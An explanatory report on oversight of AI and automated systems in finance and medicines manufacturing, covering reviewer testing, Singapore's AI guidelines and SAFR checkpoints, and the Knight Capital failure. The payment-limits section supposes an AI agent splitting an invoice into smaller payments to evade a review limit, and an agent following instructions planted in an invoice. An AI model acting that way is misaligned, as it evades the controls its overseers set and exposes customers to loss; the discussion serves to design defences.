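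According to Janssen, a record can establish a fact of this kind only if it links the events to the relevant legal category, for example by identifying an entry as a decision that a named person had authority to block. It must also capture the relation that the answer depends on, which here is the time between the analyst seeing the rating and the account opening. Adding more entries of the same sort does not help, nor does making the log tamper-proof, which shows only that nobody altered it.

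In another of Janssen's examples, one AI agent is allowed to read confidential papers about a deal, and another is allowed to send messages to the trading desk. A breach occurs if information from the papers reaches the traders, but a list of permitted actions would not show whether it had. To find out, the firm would have to record where the content of each message came from.

Janssen makes a narrow claim. A record with both features can still be incomplete or false, and the EU AI Act does not prescribe any such format. Janssen has designed an experiment, not yet run, in which three panels of experts would try to answer the same questions, one from a bare log, one from a log that also traces where information came from, and one from a record with both features. If the experts did as well with the bare log, the argument would fail. The argument is already persuasive for questions such as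 who had authority at 14:02, but the experiment would show how often real investigators get stuck.

### Why agreement rates mislead

Even a detailed record of each file leaves out the errors that nobody noticed. Suppose the tool makes 20 errors in the administrator's 1,000 files. Two analysts each review every file, and neither changes a correct result.

| Analyst | Errors corrected | Errors missed | Agreement with the AI |
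|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 18 | 2 | 98.2% |
| Inattentive | 2 | 18 | 99.8% |

The careful analyst disagrees with the tool on 18 files and agrees on 982, while the inattentive one agrees on 998. A manager who sees only these rates cannot tell how many errors each analyst missed, because the manager does not know that there were 20 to find. The manager might therefore conclude that both analysts are doing much the same job, or that the tool is excellent.

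A lower rate doesn't prove that an analyst was careful either. A third analyst might miss all 20 errors and wrongly change 18 correct results, which also gives 98.2%. A minimum override rate would be a poor target, since an analyst could meet it by changing files at random.

Recording reviewers' reasons helps somewhat. *Human review*, part of an audit toolkit from the ICO, the UK data protection regulator, expects organisations to log each override with the reasons for it. This would expose the third analyst, whose reasons would not justify the overrides, but not the inattentive one, whose only two overrides were correct. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends asking reviewers to document their reasons for agreeing as well, and auditing a sample of agreements for rubber-stamping. Written reasons for 982 agreements would soon turn into copied phrases, so auditing a sample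 is probably more useful.

An audit of agreed files can find missed errors, but such errors are rare. The inattentive analyst missed 18 errors among 998 agreed files, so a second reviewer who rechecked 100 of those files would expect to find about two. For the careful analyst, the expected number is 0.2. The firm would have to recheck a great many files to tell the two analysts apart with confidence.

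### Testing the reviewers

A known-error test avoids this problem because the firm knows how many errors there are. The administrator prepares 50 files, each with a realistic mistake in the tool's output, and mixes them into the analyst's normal work over several weeks. If the analyst catches 45, the detection rate is 90%.

Fifty files are only a sample, so chance affects the result. The Wilson method, a standard formula for proportions, gives a 95% confidence interval:

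(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the share caught (0.9), n is the number of planted errors (50) and z is 1.96. The interval runs from roughly 79% to 96%. If the administrator had set a minimum of 85%, this result would be encouraging but would not show that the analyst meets it. If the analyst had caught nine errors out of ten, the interval would be about 60% to 98%, too wide to be much use. With 180 out of 200, it would narrow to about 85% to 93%.

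The result also makes it possible to estimate missed errors from the override log. If an analyst catches about 90% of errors and corrected 18 in live work, the tool probably made about 20 errors (18 ÷ 0.9), of which the analyst missed two. Using the ends of the interval gives a range of one to five missed errors. The estimate is rough because chance also affects the 18, but the agreement rate could not provide one.

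The estimate depends on the planted errors being about as hard to spot as real ones. An obvious error, such as a passport that expired in 1987, would make analysts seem better at catching errors than they are. Past errors by the tool that people were slow to notice make better test cases. The test should also count how many correct files the analyst changes, because someone who marks every file as wrong would catch all 50 planted errors.

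Planting errors also makes them more common. With 20 real errors in 1,000 files, one file in 50 is wrong. Adding 50 planted errors raises this to one in 15, and people tend to catch a larger share of errors when errors are more common. The analyst may therefore do better in the test than in an ordinary month.

Airports have used the same technique for years. Software inserts pre-recorded images of weapons and other banned items into X-ray pictures of passengers' bags, records whether the screener notices, and then displays the answer. Screeners rarely see a real weapon, so the inserted images also give them practice and feedback they would not otherwise get. The UK government approves the set of images used on screening equipment, and the Department for Transport publishes the list. An AML analyst is in a similar position, because most investors are honest and the firm may never learn about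 the criminals it accepted.

The ICO's toolkit lists "mystery shopping" as an option, in which an organisation gives reviewers deliberately misleading information to check that their input is meaningful. The ICO also expects manageable caseloads and a way to re-examine decisions if a reviewer proves unreliable. The toolkit concerns UK data protection law and does not bind the Jersey administrator on AML. The JFSC's own onboarding scenario has the firm test the tool on known red flags but does not mention testing the analysts. The administrator could use many of the same old files to test both the tool and the analysts.

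Planted files must never lead to a real account or a real refusal. Analysts should know that the firm runs such tests, but not which files are planted. If they do poorly, the firm should first check their workload and screens. Some errors are hard for anyone to detect, as Gaube and colleagues point out, so if five analysts all miss the same planted error, the tool probably hides the information they need.

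### What a certificate covers

A firm may also show a supervisor or customer a certificate for ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. According to DQS, a company that issues these certificates, an accredited body audits the organisation's AI management system in two stages and then returns periodically to check it. A separate standard, ISO/IEC's *Requirements for bodies providing audit and certification of artificial intelligence management systems* (2025), is meant to make the certifying bodies competent, consistent and reliable.

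The certificate is useful evidence that the administrator has an organised way of managing its AI and that outsiders have checked it. However, AIQI's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) about ISO/IEC 42001* makes clear that the certificate covers the management system and not any person's competence, so it does not show that the analyst catches nine errors in ten. According to Janssen, the standard also does not define what a record must contain to prove a particular fact.

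Even detailed methods for checking compliance tend not to test how well the overseer performs. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) notes that ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for processes without specifying how to verify compliance with the Act. It proposes its own checks, divided into controls, which examine procedures and safeguards, and tests, which measure how a system behaves. It lists seven checks for human agency and oversight, including a manual override, documented governance and tamper-evident audit trails. All seven are controls, so an assessor could complete them without finding out whether the overseer notices a mistake.

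### The reviewer in medicines manufacturing

European medicines inspectors have drafted a more demanding rule. In July 2025 the European Commission and the Pharmaceutical Inspection Co-operation Scheme (PIC/S), a network of inspection authorities, began consulting on *Annex 22*, an addition to the EU's guidelines on good manufacturing practice. It covers AI in critical applications, those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity.

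A manufacturer might use a camera system to recommend which vials to reject and have an operator make the decision. Under the draft, if the manufacturer has tested the model less because the operator is there, it must include the operator's responsibility in the description of the system's intended use. It must also monitor the operator's training and consistent performance as it would for any other manual process, and keep records. The operator may have to review every output, depending on how critical the process is and how much the model has been tested.

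Jersey's guidance similarly lets firms use lighter controls when they have human review, but the JFSC does not explicitly say that firms must keep checking the reviewer's performance. Draft Annex 22 is better because it requires this of manufacturers that rely on a person instead of a test. It does not specify how much testing the operator can replace or how consistent the operator must be, so inspectors and manufacturers would still have room to disagree on both.

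The draft also requires a model to perform at least as well as the process it replaces. A manufacturer cannot show this unless it has measured how well its people do the job now, and many organisations probably have not done so. There must be enough test data for adequate statistical confidence, both overall and for each relevant subgroup, such as a factory site or a type of defect. The manufacturer should consider having the model output "undecided" when its confidence in a result is very low. In the fund administrator's case, the equivalent would be a third rating that sends the file to the senior officer.

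Monitoring individual reviewers would still miss some faults. In Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*, the consultant Sachin Bhandari describes a client whose AI tool rated the seriousness of manufacturing incidents. The quality team approved each rating, and each one looked reasonable. When the client compared several months of ratings by site, it found that the tool had never rated an incident at one site as high-risk. The tool had been trained on data from a factory that made sterile products, but this site did packaging. It relied on words such as "sterile" and, without them, gave a low or medium rating. The client now requires a formal assessment before anyone uses the tool at a site whose data it was not trained on.

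The fund administrator could make the same comparison by investors' country or type of entity. If the tool never rates a family trust as higher risk, somebody should find out why, even if the analysts agreed with its rating on every file.

Annex 22 may change considerably before it takes effect. A European Medicines Agency note (EMA, 2026) records about 1,300 public comments and an expected final text by the end of the year, but the annex was still a draft in early November. The main dispute is over generative AI, which the draft excludes from critical applications and allows elsewhere only if qualified staff take responsibility for checking that its outputs are suitable. Many commenters wanted to use it more widely. The agency held a workshop on 30 June and 1 July 2026 to reconsider the exclusion. According to the event page, EMA's *Good manufacturing practice*, the agency's questions for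 experts included how much human oversight a manufacturer still needs once it has technical guardrails, and whether some critical decisions are unsuitable for generative AI under any combination of guardrails and oversight.

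## Singapore's guidelines for financial firms: boards, managers and AI agents

In the medicines case, the quality team approved every rating, and the fault emerged only when the client compared its sites. A reviewer with a queue of files cannot easily make that comparison, so someone more senior has to arrange it. Singapore's financial supervisor expects boards and senior managers to arrange such comparisons.

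The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) issued its Guidelines on AI Risk Management on 7 October 2026. They apply to all financial institutions and all forms of AI, including AI agents. The main expectations, according to Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026), are that firms strengthen their oversight of AI risks with clear accountabilities, manage those risks across the AI life cycle, manage the risks of third-party AI, and do all this in proportion to the risk. The guidelines are not law, and ignoring them is not an offence, but MAS considers how well a firm follows its guidelines when it assesses the firm's risk.

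### Turning the board's risk appetite into a number

The board and senior management should set a clear risk appetite (the amount and kind of risk the firm is willing to accept), along with frameworks, policies and procedures for managing AI, according to *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore's financial sector* (Tan, 2026).

Suppose a Singapore bank wants an AI agent to pay suppliers on behalf of its business customers. The agent reads each invoice, matches it with an order and sends the money. It makes 5,000 payments a day, too many for the directors to review, but they can decide how much money may leave the bank each day without a person checking it. The head of payments can turn a ceiling of S$5 million a day in unchecked payments into an approval limit and a staffing plan, but can't do that with a statement that the bank has "a low appetite for AI risk".

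The directors then need to know whether the bank is staying under the ceiling. A monthly report could give them the highest daily total of unchecked payments, the errors that staff and customers found, and any changes to the agent. If the total came close to the ceiling on most days, they could ask whether the bank should hire more reviewers or slow the agent down. They would not know to ask this if they saw only a green light on a dashboard.

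Managers also have to know which AI tools the bank uses. In its November 2025 draft, MAS asked firms to identify where they use AI and keep an inventory, which serves the same purpose as Jersey's AI register.

### Impact, complexity and reliance

The draft ranked AI uses by risk materiality, which Lexplosion Solutions' *Navigating AI Risk Management In Financial Institutions In Singapore* (2026) describes as a combination of impact, complexity and reliance. Impact is the harm if the AI goes wrong. Complexity covers how hard the system is to understand and test. Reliance is how much the firm depends on the AI's output, which is greater when nobody checks it or nothing else could do the work.

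The bank might rate three of its tools like this:

| Tool | Impact | Complexity | Reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meeting summariser | Low, since a bad summary mostly wastes time | Medium, because a language model writes the text | Low, because the staff were at the meeting |
| Fraud-alert model | High, since customers lose money to missed fraud | Medium, because the method is familiar but fraud changes | Medium, because analysts check alerts but not the payments it passes |
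| Payment agent | High, since the bank may not get the money back | High, because it works in several steps with several systems | High, because most payments leave without approval |

Impact and complexity usually change when somebody alters the system or gives it a new use, but reliance can rise with no change to the software. If the fraud analysts' caseload doubles and they start closing alerts after a glance, the bank relies on the model much more than its inventory shows. The same is true once the last employee who knew how to match invoices by hand has retired. So the bank should recheck the rating when staffing changes, as well as when the supplier releases a new version. Organisations using Jersey's ladder should do the same, since human review can lower a tool's level there too.

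### Controls from testing to retirement

After a firm ranks its uses of AI, it has to control each one from development to retirement. These controls include human oversight and explainability, according to Baker McKenzie's summary of the draft.

The bank could first test the payment agent on a year of old invoices, including duplicates and a few fraudulent ones, and count how many it would have paid. It could then launch the agent with a very low approval limit and raise the limit as evidence of its reliability builds up. If the supplier replaces the underlying model, the bank should repeat the test, because a model that is better on average can still be worse at this task. When the bank retires the agent, it has to cancel the agent's access to the payment system. This step is easy to forget because software has no pass to hand back, as a departing employee would.

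According to Lexplosion Solutions, the draft also covered automation bias and decision fatigue among reviewers, and the documenting of human interventions. Automation bias and fatigue need different remedies. Automation bias can affect even a rested reviewer, and forming a view before seeing the system's answer may help. A tired reviewer makes worse decisions late in the shift, whatever the system recommends, and needs a shorter queue. A bank could check for fatigue with little effort by comparing the results of known-error tests from the start and end of the day. Records of interventions can't replace these tests because they include only the errors that reviewers caught.

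Firms can get more practical help from a handbook that banks, insurers and other companies wrote with MAS under a programme called Project MindForge. Digital Policy Alert reports that 24 organisations were involved and that the handbook was published on 20 March 2026. The handbook explains in detail how to put AI risk management into practice for traditional AI, generative AI and agents, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *MAS launches AI risk management toolkit for financial services sector* (2026). A supplement adds case studies. Hogan Lovells' *From principles to practice* treats the handbook and the guidelines as a pair. Using them together is sensible, but the handbook came out more than six months before the final guidelines, so a compliance officer who finds a difference should follow the guidelines.

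### Someone else's model

Most banks will buy a payment agent or build one on a language model from a large AI company. MAS expects firms to be accountable for the AI in the services they deliver, including AI that third parties develop, operate or provide, according to CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026).

The UK Parliament's human rights committee would probably dislike this rule, because it objects to technology companies passing liability down to their customers. But the rule is practical, because the bank's customers have a contract with the bank, and only the bank can see both the agent's payments and the invoices behind them. The rule works less well for things the bank can't see, such as an overnight update to a supplier's model that changes how the agent reads handwritten invoices. The bank can test for such changes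 and insist on advance notice in the contract, though a small bank may lack the bargaining power to get it. Without notice, the bank can still set a lower approval limit, which doesn't need the supplier's consent.

### Two deadlines and a complaint about scope

The clearest difference between the draft and final guidelines is the timetable. Linklaters reports that MAS first proposed a single 12-month transition period. The final version gives firms a second year for the more detailed work.

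| Part of the guidelines | Draft, November 2025 | Final, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Sections 3 and 4, on oversight and risk management systems | 12 months after issue | From 7 October 2027 |
| Sections 5 and 6, on life-cycle controls and capability | 12 months after issue | By 7 October 2028 |

This order is reasonable, because a firm can't match its controls to risk before it knows which tools it has and how risky they are. But it leaves an awkward year in which the board should already be overseeing the payment agent, while MAS does not yet expect the controls on the agent itself to be complete. A bank that launches an agent in 2027 would be unwise to take the full time allowed to complete those controls.

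MAS reported that respondents to the consultation expressed "strong support" for principles in proportion to risk. ASIFMA (2026), an association of financial firms in Asia, also strongly supported the aim of responsible adoption. The obvious objection is that the scope is too broad. The guidelines cover every institution and every form of AI, including a fund manager with twelve employees whose only AI tool tidies up emails. If that firm has to write a framework, appoint owners and rate each tool, it will spend money on paperwork without protecting anyone.

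MAS responds that firms should decide how best to meet the expectations given the nature and scale of their AI use. For the fund manager, that might mean a one-page policy and a list with one entry. This is good in principle, but the small firm bears the risk of misjudging what is enough, and cautious lawyers tend to overestimate it. However, exempting small firms would also have exempted a fund manager with twelve employees and an AI agent trading S$2 billion. Staff numbers are a poor guide to risk when software does the work, so the wide scope seems right, provided that supervisors accept the one-page policy.

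### When an executive answers personally

A guideline addressed to "senior management" can leave no individual responsible for following it. Several countries deal with this by making named executives accountable for specific parts of the business.

| | Singapore | UK | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Guidelines on individual accountability, in effect since 2021 | Senior managers regime, in statute and regulators' rules since 2016 | Financial Accountability Regime, in statute, for banks since 2024 and for insurers and pension trustees since 2025 |
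| What it asks | The firm identifies the senior managers responsible for its core functions | The manager takes the steps one could reasonably expect to prevent a breach in their area | The executive takes reasonable steps to prevent serious harm to the firm and material breaches of certain laws |
| Main personal risk | Losing the post, or MAS's view that the person is not fit for it | A fine or a ban | Disqualification and loss of deferred pay |

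The UK and Australian regimes judge executives on what they did, so a bad result alone does not put them in breach. In the UK, the regulator has to prove that the manager fell short of the required standard. If the payment agent sent S$3 million to a fraudster, an executive would have a good defence if they had tested the agent, used the results to set a limit and acted on the warning signs. They would not have a good defence if they had raised the limit fivefold because customers complained about delays, without asking how this would affect losses.

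Australia's statute gives more detail on what reasonable steps include. An executive needs appropriate governance and risk management, safeguards against inappropriate delegation, and procedures for finding and fixing problems. The delegation safeguards matter a good deal for AI agents. The UK's conduct rules likewise require a senior manager who delegates a responsibility to choose an appropriate person and oversee that person effectively. An AI agent is not a person in this sense, so the head of payments can't hand it responsibility for payments, but can delegate the running of the agent to an employee.

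One UK case shows how the duty applies to technology from an outside supplier. In 2018 the bank TSB moved its customers to a new IT platform, and many of them could not use their accounts properly for weeks. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises UK banks, fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620. It found that he had not taken reasonable steps to make sure TSB managed and supervised its main IT supplier adequately. The case did not involve AI, but an executive who accepts an AI supplier's assurances without checking them is in much the same position.

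The UK authorities have also asked whether they should require firms to make one senior manager responsible for AI. They reported in 2023 that most respondents did not think this would help. The respondents' view has merit, because an AI chief could not know payments, lending and fraud well enough to answer for all three. The heads of those areas might also stop worrying about their own tools, so the head of payments should be responsible for the payment agent.

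Personal accountability can also make oversight worse. An executive who fears a fine may ask for longer reports and more signatures because these are easy to show to a regulator. A reviewer who signs 400 payments a day then protects the executive better than one who reads 50 properly, at least until someone tests whether the reviewers catch errors.

### Agents that act faster than people can approve

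AI agents make all of this harder because they take actions instead of just recommending them. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body that coordinates the work of financial authorities, has called for tighter controls on them. The FSB said their risks can "materialise at great speed", as quoted in The Business Times' *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* (2026). Financial firms already use agents for fraud detection, customer service and back-office work, according to the same article.

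The FSB made its proposals in a consultation report on sound practices for responsible AI adoption. Among other questions, it asked whether the practices strike the right balance between the risks of all AI and the risks of newer kinds. The Infocomm Media Development Authority, which regulates Singapore's technology and media sector, reproduced this question in its *Response to Consultation* and focused its own comments on agents.

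Ravi Menon, a former head of MAS, wants banks and wealth managers to limit what AI agents can do with clients' money. Tan (2026) reports in *Ex-MAS chief Ravi Menon* that Menon asked an audience in November why anyone would give an AI agent looser boundaries than an experienced portfolio manager. Portfolio managers work within limits on what they can buy, how much of it and for whom.

The comparison supports limits on agents, perhaps tighter than those for a person. A portfolio manager who starts behaving oddly makes perhaps a dozen trades before a colleague says something, while an agent can make thousands. If a bank runs many copies of one agent, they may all make the same mistake at once.

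Singapore's government also has reasons not to make the limits too tight. In the same week, Gan Kim Yong, who is deputy prime minister and chairs MAS, announced three national AI missions for financial services, including one on safe transactions by agents (Gan, 2026, *Ministerial Keynote by Mr Gan Kim Yong*). MAS is therefore supervising a technology that the government wants banks to adopt, which makes it more important that the controls work in practice.

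### How SAFR would handle one payment

On 3 July 2026 MAS published a white paper with banks and financial technology companies, called *Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime* (SAFR). "Runtime" means while the system is operating. The paper addresses the problem that agents work "at a speed beyond practical human intervention", as Rajah & Tann Asia's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents* puts it. It proposes checkpoints between an agent's decision and the action, which Charltons Quantum describes as verifying and recording the proposed action before it happens.

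According to Fintech News Singapore, SAFR covers AI agents that take actions on their own, such as making payments, submitting trading orders and approving credit applications. It is not binding. Baker McKenzie (2026) stresses that SAFR is neither regulatory guidance nor a statement of what supervisors expect, and a bank can use another method.

The framework covers what the agent may do, how the firm assesses each proposed action before it takes effect, and which records the firm keeps. For example, suppose the payment agent receives a furniture supplier's invoice for S$18,000 that lists a new bank account.

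**Authorisation.** Before the agent starts work, the bank defines its mandate. The agent may pay invoices that match an order, from the accounts of customers who have signed up, in Singapore dollars, up to a set amount. It may not open accounts, change its own limits or lend money. The bank should enforce the mandate in the payment system as well as in the agent's instructions, because a language model can misread its instructions or follow ones that an attacker has planted in an invoice.

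**The check.** The agent proposes to pay the S$18,000, but no money moves yet. Separate software compares the proposal with the mandate and the bank's rules, and can approve the payment, refuse it or refer it to a person. Here it refers the payment because the amount is above the bank's S$10,000 limit and because the supplier's account has changed, which is a common sign of invoice fraud. The changed account would have led to a referral even if the payment were only S$200.

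An employee sees the invoice, the order, the old and new account numbers and the reasons for the referral. The employee phones the supplier on the number the bank already had, not the one on the invoice. The supplier has never heard of the new account, so the employee refuses the payment.

SAFR's records are meant to support review, accountability and remedies when the outcome differs from what the firm intended. For this payment, the bank would keep the agent's proposal, the rules the software applied, what the employee's screen showed, the employee's name and authority, and the decision and when it was made. If the employee approved the payment, the bank could later check whether the screen had shown the change of account.

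The bank must also decide what happens if nobody answers the referral. If the payment waits, it can't go out without an employee's approval, but a supplier may get paid late. If the payment goes out automatically after an hour, an employee can stop it only within that hour, so the limit protects the bank only when the team isn't busy. Waiting is clearly better for payments that the bank can't get back.

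Overseeing models and controlling them at the moment they act are better seen as complementary, although A-Team Insight's *MAS Moves Agentic AI Governance From Model Oversight to Runtime Control* presents SAFR as a shift from the first to the second. A checkpoint can apply only the rules that somebody thought of. If the agent pays the same S$900 invoice twice and the bank has no rule against duplicates, both payments fall within the mandate and nobody is alerted. Only someone who studies the agent's results over time is likely to notice that the bank needs another rule.

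### Where to set the limit

The bank still has to choose the amount above which a person must approve. Suppose its 5,000 daily payments, worth S$16.65 million in total, look like this:

| Size of payment | Payments a day | Total value |
|---|---|---|
| Up to S$1,000 | 3,500 | S$1.05 million |
| S$1,000 to S$10,000 | 1,200 | S$3.6 million |
| S$10,000 to S$50,000 | 250 | S$5 million |
| S$50,000 to S$250,000 | 45 | S$4.5 million |
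| Above S$250,000 | 5 | S$2.5 million |

If a proper check takes six minutes, the limit determines both the reviewers' workload and the value that leaves unreviewed:

reviewer hours = number of payments above the limit × 6 ÷ 60

unreviewed exposure = total value of payments at or below the limit

| Limit | Reviews a day | Reviewer hours a day | Unreviewed exposure a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| S$250,000 | 5 | 0.5 | S$14.15 million (85%) |
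| S$50,000 | 50 | 5 | S$9.65 million (58%) |
| S$10,000 | 300 | 30 | S$4.65 million (28%) |
| S$1,000 | 1,500 | 150 | S$1.05 million (6%) |
| No unreviewed payments | 5,000 | 500 | None |

With a board ceiling of S$5 million, the limit has to be about S$10,000. That requires 30 hours of checking a day, or five people reviewing for six hours each. Checking everything would take more than 80 people, which would leave the bank little reason to have bought the agent.

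As the limit falls, each extra hour of review saves less money. Suppose 0.1% of the money would go to the wrong place, reviewers catch 80% of such payments, and an hour of review costs S$50. Lowering the limit from S$50,000 to S$10,000 takes another 25 hours of review a day, which costs S$1,250 and saves S$4,000. Lowering it again to S$1,000 takes a further 120 hours a day, which costs S$6,000 and saves only S$2,880. On these figures, S$10,000 is the best limit in the table. With an error rate of 0.3%, lowering the limit to S$1,000 would also pay for itself, so the bank needs to measure its error rate before choosing.

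The calculation also assumes that the bank hires the extra reviewers, which it often won't. If the same five people have to check every payment above S$1,000, they have 72 seconds for each one. If they then catch 30% of the money in wrong payments instead of 80%, they would stop S$4,680 a day, compared with S$9,600 under the higher limit. The policy would look much stricter to a supervisor but prevent less than half as much loss. A firm that lowers its limit should therefore report the minutes spent per review as well as the new limit.

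A limit on single payments doesn't protect the bank from many small ones. An agent that finds a S$40,000 invoice stuck in the queue might pay it in five parts of S$8,000, perhaps only to finish the task. A fraudster could also send five smaller invoices to stay under the limit. The limit also doesn't stop a faulty agent from making far more payments than usual. If it sent 100,000 payments of S$9,999 in a day, almost S$1 billion could leave without anyone's approval. The bank therefore also needs limits on the total paid to each supplier, the number of payments an hour and the day's unreviewed total. The limit on the day's total lets software enforce the board's S$5 million ceiling. When the agent reaches any of these limits, it should stop until a person has looked into it.

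Below the limit, the bank can check a random sample. Checking 2% of the day's 4,700 smaller payments means reviewing 94, which takes about nine hours. If one payment in 1,000 is wrong, the sample will turn up an error about once every 11 days. Sampling is therefore nearly useless for catching individual mistakes, but very good at catching faults that affect many payments. If an update makes the agent misread 5% of invoices, the day's sample has a more than 99% chance of including at least one affected payment.

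### Responsibility for the process

These numbers support the view that responsibility for the process should replace the review of individual cases. A bank's chief operating officer has always answered for how the department worked without approving each payment its clerks made. The experiments on human reviewers also support this view. If people often miss errors even when they check every case, a firm may do better to spend the money on testing, limits and sample checks. An executive who chose the limit and can change it also has more influence on the outcome than an employee who reviews a single payment.

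This could leave oversight in name only. The bank could appoint an "accountable executive" who approves a framework once a year and never learns what the agent does. That executive would then take the blame when something went wrong, like the operator in Green's account of the moral crumple zone. The comparison with the clerks is also incomplete, because a clerk who thought an instruction was wrong could refuse it or ask a colleague, and anyone in a department of fifty might notice something odd. When an agent replaces all of them, the manager loses a source of warnings that nobody had to design.

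Process-level responsibility also does little for the person affected by a decision. A supplier who is paid twice can return the money, but a low average error rate doesn't help an applicant whose loan an agent wrongly refused. In the EU, the bank would also need an exception under Article 22 of the GDPR for that decision, however well it ran the process.

So the choice should depend on the action. For small payments that the bank can recover, limits and samples are better than a person clicking "approve" thousands of times. For large or irreversible actions, and for decisions that seriously affect someone's life, a person should still review each case, and there should be few enough cases to review properly. Baum and Laux's condition that somebody can later revise limits set in advance is a good test of the process-level part. If the head of payments has never moved the S$10,000 limit and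 can't name a result that would make them move it, no one is overseeing that limit.

MAS plans to consult firms in 2027 on what further guidance they need for agents. It could usefully ask them to report how much value their agents move each day without a person's approval, how long reviewers spend on transactions that do need approval, and what share of planted errors those reviewers catch. A bank that has chosen its limit carefully will already have the first two figures.

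## Knight Capital and the rules for automated trading: being able to stop a system

A limit on an automated system works only if reaching it makes the system stop. On 1 August 2012, trading software at the American stockbroker Knight Capital filled an account with billions of dollars' worth of unwanted shares. The account had a $2 million limit, but nobody had connected the limit to the software. Knight took about 45 minutes to stop the software and lost more than $460 million.

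Knight's software used no AI and followed fixed rules that programmers had written, but its failure still shows what a stop control for AI needs. A stop control is a technical means for a named, authorised person to halt an automated system at once.

The main source is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Knight agreed to pay $12 million without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC (2013) called the case its first enforcement action under the market access rule, which requires brokers to control the risks of trading directly on exchanges.

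### Eight servers and 97 emails

Knight used an automated router to send customers' orders to the market. If a customer wanted 10,000 shares, the router could split that "parent" order into smaller "child" orders. An old function in the router, called Power Peg, had a counter that stopped it once the parent order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to another part of the program without retesting Power Peg.

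In July 2012 Knight installed new code so that its customers could take part in a New York Stock Exchange programme for retail investors. The new code reused a yes-or-no setting that had once switched on Power Peg. A technician missed one of the eight servers when replacing the old code, so the setting could still switch on Power Peg there. Nobody checked the work, and no written procedure required a check.

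On 1 August, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth server, the setting activated Power Peg, which kept sending child orders because it no longer had a working counter. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the customers' orders were complete but did not send that information to the router. The router turned 212 small customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks.

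Knight had a chance to find the fault before the market opened at 9:30. From about 8:01, its system sent 97 emails to a group of staff, naming the router and describing the error as "Power Peg disabled". Nobody acted on them. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff did not usually read them. Anyone who opened one would also have needed to know that Power Peg was a function the firm had abandoned nine years earlier.

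### What a faster stop would have saved

A loss of $460 million over 45 minutes comes to about $10.2 million a minute. If the loss had built up at a constant rate, an earlier stop would have had these results:

| Stop after | Loss | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | $10 million | $450 million |
| 5 minutes | $51 million | $409 million |
| 15 minutes | $153 million | $307 million |

The constant rate is a simplification, because the final loss depended on the prices at which Knight later sold the shares, and an attempted repair made the fault worse partway through. The early minutes may therefore have cost less than average, in which case a quick stop would have saved even more.

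Knight ended up owning about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. If the two positions had grown at a constant rate, together they would have passed the account's $2 million limit in less than a second. No employee can react that fast, so Knight needed software to enforce the limit. It knew how to do this, since one of its trading groups had strategies that shut down automatically when they breached their profit and loss limits.

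### Five conditions for stopping

Knight had people on the loop. Senior staff were watching the right account when the market opened and saw the positions growing, but they still could not stop the router quickly. Stopping it quickly required a signal that reached someone, the knowledge to read it, the authority to act, a working control and a safe state for the router to stop in.

| Condition | What Knight had |
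|---|---|
| Signal | Unread emails before the open, then a visible build-up of shares |
| Knowledge | A screen without limits or alerts, and no quick way to trace the trades |
| Authority | No clear guidance on when to disconnect a system |
| Working control | No procedure for halting the router when it misbehaved |
| Safe state | About $6.65 billion of positions still open after the stop |

The monitoring screen displayed positions but not their limits, so staff had to remember the limits. It also lagged when trading was heavy, which made its figures wrong when staff most needed them. The account collected trades from several sources, and staff could not quickly tell where the new ones were coming from.

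Knight left the problem mainly to its technology team, which looked for the cause while the router kept trading. The team suspected the new code, which is often at fault after an update, and removed it from the seven servers where it was working. That left the old code on those servers too, so more orders set off Power Peg. If the team had disconnected the router first, the wrong guess would only have delayed the fix. The SEC found that Knight needed clear guidance for its technology staff on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. Without such guidance, an engineer has to decide alone whether a suspicion justifies cutting off the firm's customers.

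Knight eventually stopped the orders, so it had some way to do so. But it still held the unwanted positions, which were in different stocks and did not cancel each other out. The EU AI Act requires that a stop leave a high-risk system "in a safe state", and a halted router would hardly meet that description while its owner still had billions of dollars at risk.

### The EU's rules for trading algorithms

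*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* sets out what investment firms must have in place when they trade by algorithm. It supplements MiFID II, the EU's main law on investment firms and markets, and covers human oversight, cybersecurity and business continuity.

Several of its rules would have applied before Knight's router made any bad trades. A person designated by senior management must authorise each new or substantially updated algorithm, and the firm must record who made and who approved each material change. The reviewer might have caught the missed server, but only by checking the servers as well as the code.

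While a firm is sending orders, both the trader in charge and an independent risk function must monitor its algorithmic trading in real time. The monitoring system must generate alerts within five seconds of the relevant event. At Knight's average rate of loss, five seconds would have cost about $850,000. Staff must respond "as soon as possible", but the rules set no fixed deadline, so in a similar failure most of the loss would build up after the alert. Firms must also test their communication channels to ensure that staff with enough authority can reach each other in an emergency.

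The best-known requirement is the "kill functionality", which lets a firm immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders on any or all trading venues. The firm must also know which algorithm and which trader, desk or client is responsible for each order, because otherwise it could only cancel everything. Compliance staff must have access to the function or be in constant contact with someone who does.

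Cancelling orders would not have been enough for Knight, because it does not undo completed trades and the faulty router would have sent new orders. The regulation therefore also requires arrangements for shutting down the algorithm or trading system itself, and automatic throttles that act without anyone noticing a problem. After a set number of repeated executions, a throttle disables the system until a designated employee switches it back on. In Baum and Laux's terms, the employee becomes a gate for restarting. For a system as fast as Knight's router, which was making nearly 1,500 trades a second, this works much better than a switch for stopping, because if the employee is slow to act, the firm loses trading time instead of money it never meant to risk.

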